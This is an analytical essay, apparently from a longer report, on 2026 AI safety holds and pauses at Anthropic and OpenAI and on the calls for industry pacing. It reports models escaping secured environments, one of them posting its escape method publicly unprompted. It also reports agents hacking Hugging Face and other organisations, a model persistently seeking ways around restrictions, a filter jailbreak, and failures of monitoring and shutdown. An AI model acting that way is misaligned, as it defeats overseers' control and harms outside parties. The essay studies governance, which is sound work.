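So Anthropic shortened the wait by dropping its requirement that the filter be precise. Dropping the other requirement, that the filter be hard to evade, would have been more worrying, because a weak filter could harm anyone with a computer, whereas an imprecise one mostly harms people whose harmless requests it blocks. The change also means that a crude filter might have been ready sooner. Anthropic was already running cyber classifiers on Mythos Preview in April, but only to monitor its partners, not to block them. Most of the remaining work was probably making the classifiers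 hard to evade, and it is difficult to say how much of that Anthropic could have done earlier.

The episode also bears on the deadline claim, the idea that the threat of a pause gets safety work done. Anthropic had a valuable model that it felt unable to sell, and it built the safeguards within a few months. A pause commitment should have the same effect, but in this case no one had committed to a pause, and the pressure came from the hold itself. That pressure probably also explains why the company settled for imprecise filters.

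### The government's intervention in June

Three days after the launch, customers lost Fable 5 again. This time the decision was the US government's.

In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) traced the events to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. It then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

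The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to switch both models off for everyone to comply. It also disputed the reasoning behind the order. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen this method find were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

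Anthropic was defending its main product, but its argument is reasonable. Nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, and Anthropic had said so when it launched Fable 5. The example also shows why cyber requests are hard to filter, since a programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. But Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning that these abilities were too dangerous for the public, and officials who believed the warnings had some reason to be alarmed by news of a way around the filters.

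The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers but said nothing about Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, noted that under a new restriction Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8.

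Customers had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days in total. Those days are not part of Amodei's four months, and neither they nor the new restriction on coding is a measure of what was lost through Anthropic's own caution.

These events are evidence about the claim that safeguards speed up deployment by making people confident in a product. Anthropic had delayed its model, tested the filters with the government's help and published hundreds of pages about the results, but it still became the first developer to have the US government force a leading model off the market. Politics makes this evidence harder to interpret, because Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration over a Pentagon contract, and Nolan reported that security agencies had grown uneasy as the company gave Mythos to more organisations. The government might have warned a less unpopular company and given it a week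 to respond, but Anthropic's safety work didn't earn enough trust to prevent the shutdown.

### Computing capacity and publicity

Anthropic may have had reasons besides safety for withholding its Mythos models, the most obvious being a shortage of computing capacity. Mythos Preview was expensive to use, at $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Anthropic did not expect to meet demand even for the cheaper Fable 5. It planned to include that model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity to include it again.

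This is indirect evidence that Anthropic would have struggled to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April, but a shortage of computers doesn't explain the hold very well. A company with only that problem could raise the price or limit each customer's use, and wouldn't need to restrict its partners to cyberdefence or spend weeks building filters. The shortage more likely reduced the sales Anthropic lost because of the hold, since it may have been able to serve only a small part of the demand in the spring.

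Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is a very effective way to advertise its abilities, and Project Glasswing gave the model to some of the world's largest companies, which might later become large customers. But outside testers confirmed the abilities Anthropic described. The UK AI Security Institute judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The attention also harmed Anthropic considerably in June. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, wrote that no company's warnings had been turned against it quite so brutally.

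Anthropic could have held the model back for both safety and publicity. If it had wanted only the publicity, it could have made the same announcement and released the model two weeks later. The long wait and the large investment in filters are easier to explain if the company believed what it said about the danger.

### What the hold cost Anthropic

Amodei wrote in his October reply to Calvin that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin reported. The available evidence on rivals fits this claim fairly well.

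When Fable 5 came out, no public model from another company matched Mythos at hacking. On the exploitation benchmark, Mythos Preview reached 69% of the possible milestones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 34%. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, but the UK AI Security Institute also found that GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested, was behind both Mythos models. On 2 June Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. The first near match, a Chinese model called GLM-5.3, came sooner. In October Anthropic said it was almost as good as Mythos at cyber exploits. By then OpenAI had placed its Astra model at its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

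If the lead in this one skill lasted from February to October, or about eight months, Anthropic kept the model off the general market for about half of it. But most customers don't buy a model for its ability to break into computers, and the lead in other kinds of work may have been longer or shorter. Anthropic also still had a lead when the hold ended. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the company's claim that Fable 5 outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark.

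The hold didn't apply to Anthropic's own staff, who used Mythos Preview throughout. In a survey, technical employees estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that its research sped up by much less than that, because testing new ideas also takes computing power, but no rival could buy the same benefit. Anthropic hopes to use each model to build the next one, so using Mythos Preview internally during the hold may be worth more to it than the time it gave up in the market.

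The hold therefore also offered no protection against dangers inside the company. A tester asked an early internal version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher, and it did both. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The only safeguard that delayed Anthropic's own use of the model was the 24-hour review in February.

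Investors don't seem to have minded the hold. By mid-June Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Nolan. The funding round supports the commercial claim but doesn't show how many sales Anthropic lost, since investors might have valued the company more highly if Mythos had gone on sale in April.

### What the public gained and lost

Anthropic reported in June that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity. It said the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to the human work of verifying them, telling the software's makers and getting repairs installed. Partners were also increasingly using the model to write the repairs. Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws had been fixed. Attackers can still exploit an unrepaired flaw, so the number found is an upper limit on the protection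 partners had gained.

Access was also narrow. Anthropic announced about 150 further partners a week before the general release, and each had to pass security checks before starting. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need tools like this. A small hospital or a town's water company had no access in the spring unless it was a partner, though it may have benefited when other partners repaired software it used.

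Defenders still had a head start after the hold ended, because Fable's filters kept its hacking skills from the public while partners went on using Mythos 5. The threat to that head start was a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos about six months after partners got access. The filters therefore protected defenders for roughly four months after June, twice as long as the hold had since April. This suggests that the hold served to give Anthropic time to build the filters, which was how the company had described its plan.

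The hold meant that ordinary customers had to wait. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be useful in software engineering, office work and science, but the people who started using it in June could not get that help from Mythos Preview in April. The company acknowledged this drawback at the launch, when it wrote that Fable 5 had great potential for science and that it did not want its filters' mistakes to get in the way. Closing even a few hundred serious holes in software that hundreds of millions of people depend on probably justifies a delay of two to four months. The judgement would be much harder if the wait had been two years, or if the partners had found only minor flaws.

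### Calvin's nine criticisms and Amodei's nine decisions

The hold came up again in October during a dispute over a draft AI bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft had leaked, and safety advocates criticized it. On 19 October Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that Anthropic's response still did not address the central criticism. He listed nine things he thought were hard to reconcile with the company's reputation for safety, and Amodei answered two days later in a long post.

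Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list. Four items concern how hard Anthropic is pushing AI forward. It has a team designing its own chips, it has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, it uses a lot of that power to speed up AI research, and Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two items concern its written frameworks, the February 2026 policy revision and the weaker compliance framework. The other three concern what Anthropic says in public and to politicians. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from this. After the White House announced an agreement with AI companies, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It also drafted the bill, which would have overridden parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely difficult for the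 federal government to block a dangerous system.

Amodei called the first four items ordinary business that predated his call for companies to pace AI development. He stood by the changes to the frameworks, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. He replied mainly with his own list of nine decisions that involved sacrifices.

| Amodei's decision | Kind | Bearing on whether safety slows AI down |
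|---|---|---|
| Holding back the Mythos models | Safeguard on a model | Direct: it delayed general release |
| Strict biological filters | Safeguard on a model | Direct: they restricted use after release |
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political advocacy | Indirect: the law makes rivals publish frameworks too |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political advocacy | None |
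| Supporting export controls | Political advocacy | Indirect: they could give American companies more time |
| Clashing with the Department of War (the Pentagon) | Limit on sales | None: it put revenue at risk |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Limit on sales | None: it gave up revenue |
| Publishing long safety reports | Disclosure | Slight: the reports take staff time |
| Contributing 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | Giving | None |

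Only the first two are safeguards that could delay a model or limit what people do with it. The others may be admirable, and some certainly had drawbacks for Anthropic. The Pentagon responded to the dispute by designating the company a supply chain risk, as Stan recounts, and Amodei points out that it backed SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular. But a company could do all seven and still release every model on the first possible day, so they are very weak evidence about whether careful development is slower.

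The two relevant ones count against the claim that safety requires no real sacrifice. Amodei presents them as sacrifices, which is convincing only to the extent that Anthropic lost something by making them, and one safeguard used up four months of a valuable lead. He doesn't try to use those four months to show both that Anthropic makes real sacrifices for safety and that safety requires none, which would be contradictory. His argument about the race to the top needs only the claim that a careful developer can succeed commercially. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same claim a month later, telling Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially".

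Calvin's first four items are similarly weak as evidence of hypocrisy. Spending heavily to speed up AI research contradicts a commitment to safety only if speed and safety conflict, and Anthropic's supporters would deny that they do. But the items are a useful corrective to the story of the hold, which slowed customers' access much more than it slowed the company. In the same year that Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for safety reasons, it was using its own models to build the next ones faster.

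Commentators were divided over how much credit Amodei deserved. Mowshowitz was delighted by Amodei's detailed reply and did not believe that any of the nine decisions was a cynical scheme, but he thought a company could be the best available and still not be good enough. Others were much harsher by the time Anthropic went public in November. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". On the day of the share offering, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Delaying the release of Mythos does not meet that demand, because Anthropic's researchers had the model all along.

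## OpenAI's case for learning by release, and its 2026 training pauses

Anthropic kept its Mythos models from ordinary customers for months while its own staff used them. In its two training pauses of 2026, OpenAI instead stopped much of the work on its most advanced models, while its customers kept the products they already had. The pauses also tested OpenAI's long-standing argument that releasing AI is one of the best ways to make it safe.

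### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is to release successive models so that the company and society learn from their use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains the reasoning. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could learn very little about AGI from today's systems, and could prepare for it only by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way.

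OpenAI argues that if AI progress is continuous, consecutive models are similar enough that releasing one helps the company learn about the next. The company can see how people try to misuse the model. Release also lets society adapt to the technology in small steps and gives people the benefits sooner. OpenAI concludes that in such a world, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

This argument goes further than any of the four compatibility claims. Those claims treat a safeguard as something a developer adds to a model, and they differ over its drawbacks and benefits. If release is itself part of the safety work, then waiting also sets back safety. Suppose a company can finish the safeguards for its next model only after watching people use the current one for eight weeks. If it holds the current model back for 12 weeks, it will also finish the next model's safeguards 12 weeks late.

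But this argument for releasing models doesn't justify releasing them in quick succession. If a company needs four months to learn from a model and releases a new one every two months, each release relies on lessons from two models earlier. OpenAI noted in its Preparedness Framework that it could deploy better models more often than ever, and it responded by relying more on automated tests that could keep up. Automated tests mostly measure dangers that somebody has already thought of, whereas much of the point of learning by release is to find unexpected ones.

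OpenAI doesn't claim that release is always the safe choice. In its 2025 statement, it concedes that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones, and that some failures could be irrecoverable. It also expects that some future models may pose unacceptable risks even given their benefits. In those cases, OpenAI might test the model in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release something the model produced while keeping the model itself internal.

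### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI illustrated its change of mind with GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that it at first declined to release because of concerns about malicious uses. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI described this as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power, which made sense only if AI was going to advance in a sudden jump.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, he said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each stage, and that security experts had appreciated the care. In his view, the company was already practising iterative deployment in 2019, and its caution had been responsible.

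Brundage's argument is convincing. A staged release is still learning by release, only with a smaller first step. Nobody could be sure in 2019 that GPT-2 was as harmless as it looks now, and the public lost little by waiting for a model of such limited use. The same degree of caution would deprive people of more today, because the models are far more useful.

OpenAI seems to have softened the passage. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which the company "didn't release the model" and had shown caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems. The current version, which is closer to Brundage's account, says that OpenAI "initially" didn't release it and that treating weak systems cautiously was a way to learn about safety.

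### What has to be true for release to make AI safer

The argument depends on harms growing gradually. A company that sees people commit small frauds with one model can prepare for larger frauds with the next, but it gets no such warning of an ability that first appears fully formed in a new model.

The case for learning by release also depends on harms appearing after release, when the learning is supposed to happen. If a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, lessons from customers come too late to prevent it.

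Finally, people must be able to undo the harm, or at least recover from it. A company can reasonably learn about spam from a wave of it, but nobody should wait for the first attack to learn about biological weapons. OpenAI can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights other people have downloaded.

OpenAI designed its Preparedness Framework for dangers that don't fit this last premise. One criterion for tracking a danger under the framework is whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it immediately or have no feasible way to put it right. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that past deployments are an important source of information, but entirely new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

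The two documents are therefore more compatible than they first appear. OpenAI can learn about everyday harms from its users and rely on the framework for harms that are too dangerous to learn about that way. This works only if the company can recognise the more dangerous harms in advance and has its safeguards in place by the time a model becomes dangerous.

### What High and Critical require

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the framework's High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The requirements on theft and misuse are the same as in biology. Before using the model on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, the possibility that the model will cause harm of its own accord. According to the framework, a model with these skills that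 can also work alone for long periods might get around the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if it does not plan to release the model. The same requirement applies at the Critical level in biology.

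The framework also has thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and this level calls only for stronger security. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The same duty to halt applies at this level.

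In 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and had not yet specified the safeguards for it. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Under the framework, a halt depends on a model's capabilities rather than on whether something has gone wrong. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the information and review whether they are sufficient, but that promise does not require it to stop work in the meantime. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the evidence, tries to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

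### Learning from use inside the company

OpenAI extended the idea of iterative deployment in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which the company had given to a limited number of its own staff. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

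OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

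OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience is good evidence that a company can learn things from real use that no fixed set of tests would reveal. But in its original policy, OpenAI also promised that society would have time to adapt and that people would benefit from AI, and neither happens when only OpenAI's staff have the model. If a company can learn this much from limited internal use, it has less need to hurry the public release.

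### The pause announced on 18 August

The two larger pauses followed incidents in July and September in which models inside OpenAI got past controls meant to isolate them. In the July incident, the models also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could resume.

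OpenAI raised a second concern on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

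On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that these two developments had led it to slow its scaling. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. A significant amount of work on Astra was also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research due to move first.

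The two-week pause was therefore only part of the disruption. Some restrictions began in July, and OpenAI gave no date for starting the largest run. It acknowledged great cost and delays but quantified neither. The pause may have delayed future models by more than two weeks, because staff had to rebuild the systems they worked on, or by less, because they could continue other research.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The company extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the work.

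Part of this monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect what the model is trying to do. Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

Anthropic saw no need to copy the pause, arguing that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is hard to accept, because Anthropic has admitted that its own agents also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

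### How OpenAI rated and released Astra

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and said OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

The release came 27 days after OpenAI first said, on 7 August, that Astra might be Critical. The safeguards probably delayed the launch by less than that, because the model was still in training later in August.

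For some uses, the delay continued after the launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features, and that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. OpenAI had also released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about malicious uses, but this time its caution was harder to call excessive.

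It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything its framework required during development. The framework requires a halt at the Critical level, but OpenAI only slowed down, and some training and testing of Astra continued in August under its strictest security requirements. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had specified the safeguards for that work and was not yet sure the model was Critical. But the framework had not yet set the Critical standard, so outsiders had no published standard to check against. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework, although it had said in 2025 that it expected to update it before any model reached that level.

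OpenAI may also have reached the threshold before Astra, with a different unreleased model, the one that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) in July that it might have. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the model had used a previously unknown flaw to get out and attack another company. Another expert noted that the threshold requires flaws "of all severity levels", and that these might not have been severe enough. The wording allows either view. If OpenAI had reached the threshold, the framework should have stopped development before the incident, and it didn't because OpenAI had not recognised what the model could do.

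### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

The September incident happened during a training run on the 20th. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause was to last until the company had confirmed its fix and attacked its own systems to look for other weaknesses.

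OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. The wider halt came after the decision to stop the first run, and OpenAI announced it only on 25 September, so it may have been shorter, possibly as little as six days.

The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. But TechSpot reported that OpenAI decided not to resume the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment. OpenAI has since said that the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but that summary doesn't estimate by how much.

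The new monitoring worked well in September, but the procedure for stopping a run did not. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Under the rules announced in August, staff had half an hour from the alert to rule out a real problem or stop the run.

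### Whether the framework or events caused the pauses

OpenAI took several different measures in these months, and they had different causes.

| Measure | What prompted it | Whether the framework required it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on running code and using internet tools, from July | The July incident | No |
| Slower development of Astra, from 7 August | The finding that Astra might be Critical | Yes |
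| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Both, by OpenAI's account | Unclear |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment | Probably not |
| Pause of 20 September to 1 October | The September incident | Probably not |

Astra is the clearest case so far of a written threshold slowing a model's development. OpenAI had written in advance that a model with Astra's abilities would need safeguards during training, and it acted on this. Anthropic's managers, by contrast, held back Mythos Preview without being required to. The Astra case is a success for OpenAI's framework, even if the company interpreted "halt" loosely.

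OpenAI paused training in September in response to an event, and its explanation did not mention a capability threshold. It said that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. If the model was Critical, one could argue that the framework required the pause anyway, because a Critical model must have sufficient safeguards during development and these had just failed. OpenAI did not rely on this argument.

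Stopping after an accident is sensible, and airlines and regulators do the same when they ground a type of aircraft. But a responsible company would stop even without a framework. A framework is supposed to prompt action before the accident, and it did so only for Astra.

### The premises after the incidents

Both incidents count against the premise that harms appear after release, because they happened while OpenAI was training or testing models that the public could not use. Hugging Face was exposed to the danger even though it was not a customer for the model and got none of the benefits that are supposed to justify an early release.

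Part of the danger came from the testing itself. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models in the July incident had reduced safeguards so that the company could test them fully. A developer must run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so the developer needs strong containment before knowing which threshold the model has crossed.

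The evidence on whether harms grow gradually is mixed. OpenAI had a warning from the long-running model, which it had already paused and returned to limited use by the time it wrote about it on 20 July. The incidents have also not become steadily worse, since OpenAI considered the one in September less serious than earlier ones. Iterative deployment depends on small steps like these. But the long-running model's persistence was new enough that the company's tests missed it, so releasing earlier models had not prepared OpenAI for it. A gradual increase in danger also helps a company only if it applies each lesson widely and quickly. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring of that model but had not extended monitoring to all similar work when the July incident happened.

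People could recover from these harms. Neither incident came close to the framework's definition of severe harm, and OpenAI could abandon a training run that had gone wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a model with Astra's abilities escaped and attacked many well-protected systems. One of the main protections against that is the same isolation that failed in July and September.

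Learning by release still works well for many everyday problems, and the case of the long-running model shows that limited use can make a later release safer. The approach is much less convincing as a reason to move fast with the most capable models. OpenAI learned a great deal from its incidents, but it had to stop work to apply the lessons.

### Safety cases and reviews before each stage

OpenAI responded by doing more of its safety work before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because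 models behave in new and unexpected ways at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The September incident shows the limits of such a document, because OpenAI already had a safety case for the run and its central assumption was false. Trying harder to disprove that assumption might have helped, but writing the case more carefully might not have.

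*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI, before resuming training, moved training and evaluation into offline environments and set its strongest models to attack the barriers around them. The models found further weaknesses. In August the company had said it expected AI to do most security work soon, including defending against other AI. If so, progress in AI will speed up some safeguards as well as create the need for them. But a company has to build and contain a powerful model before it can use that model to improve the containment.

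OpenAI's November account of managing frontier risk divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and it uses safety cases to argue that the model is ready. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects one. When someone orders a research job to stop, the system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. The cutoff addresses the failure in September, when staff knew about the problem within 18 minutes but the run continued for hours.

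With these changes, OpenAI largely abandons the premise that harms begin only at release. The changes also make safety work more likely to slow development, because it can now delay a model at three points, and the earlier formula for delay applies separately to each. A delay before staff can use a model may slow OpenAI more than a delay before launch, since its researchers use new models in their work.

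The reviews could also save time by preventing emergencies. If OpenAI had strengthened its containment enough in August, it might have avoided the September pause and kept the training run it abandoned. The saving would have been modest because staff had to do the same security work either way, but they could have done it while training continued instead of stopping everything at once. This is the best support in OpenAI's record for the idea that safeguards speed up progress, and it depends on doing the work early.

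How much the reviews will constrain OpenAI depends on whether the reviewers ever say no, and OpenAI still runs the reviews. It has also begun to admit outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessors may make it harder for the company to pass a weak safety case unnoticed.

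OpenAI does not expect the new arrangements to end the delays. When it announced the second pause, it said it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI has therefore accepted that safety will sometimes slow it down, whatever it learns from its releases.

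## The 2026 calls to slow down and Anthropic's six-week delay

The delays of spring and summer 2026 were responses to particular models or incidents. In September, Amodei called for pacing across the industry, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model, and on the same day Altman proposed limits on how capable AI should become.

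### The employees' statement

The idea already had wide support inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

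The signatories want the world to be able to slow down, but they don't ask anyone to do so yet. They write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which implies that slowing down alone would put a company at a disadvantage.

Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. Stephanie Chan, a scientist at Google, counted Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

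### Why Amodei no longer thinks investment is enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always put a substantial part of its effort into safety. Over the previous few months, he had become convinced that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities to give safety work time to catch up. He gave two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Faster progress can leave safety research behind. If researchers need six months to learn how to control a new generation of models and one arrives every 12 months, they finish with time to spare. If one arrives every four months, they fall further behind each time, and a bigger budget may not help if the work has to happen in sequence. AI can also speed up safety research,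 so the gap may grow more slowly than this, but there is no guarantee that safety research will speed up as much as AI development.

His other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, the level Anthropic's first safety policy called catastrophic. This is a worry rather than a calculated forecast. He also said milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and argued that every company should act as if the worst incident had been its own.

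He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, a permanent place inside it. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and would examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
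3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Because evaluators can report whether a company is slowing down but do not make it do so, the September essay asked for pacing without committing Anthropic to any.

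### Why not in 2023?

People had been calling for a pause since at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for one. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what goes wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

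This is a good argument about alignment research, but other kinds of safety work don't require a powerful model. Companies could have spent extra time in 2023 protecting their models from theft, and governments could have trained inspectors and started negotiating. Anthropic's own delay is partly to protect its next model's weights. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), observed that this kind of security had long been necessary.

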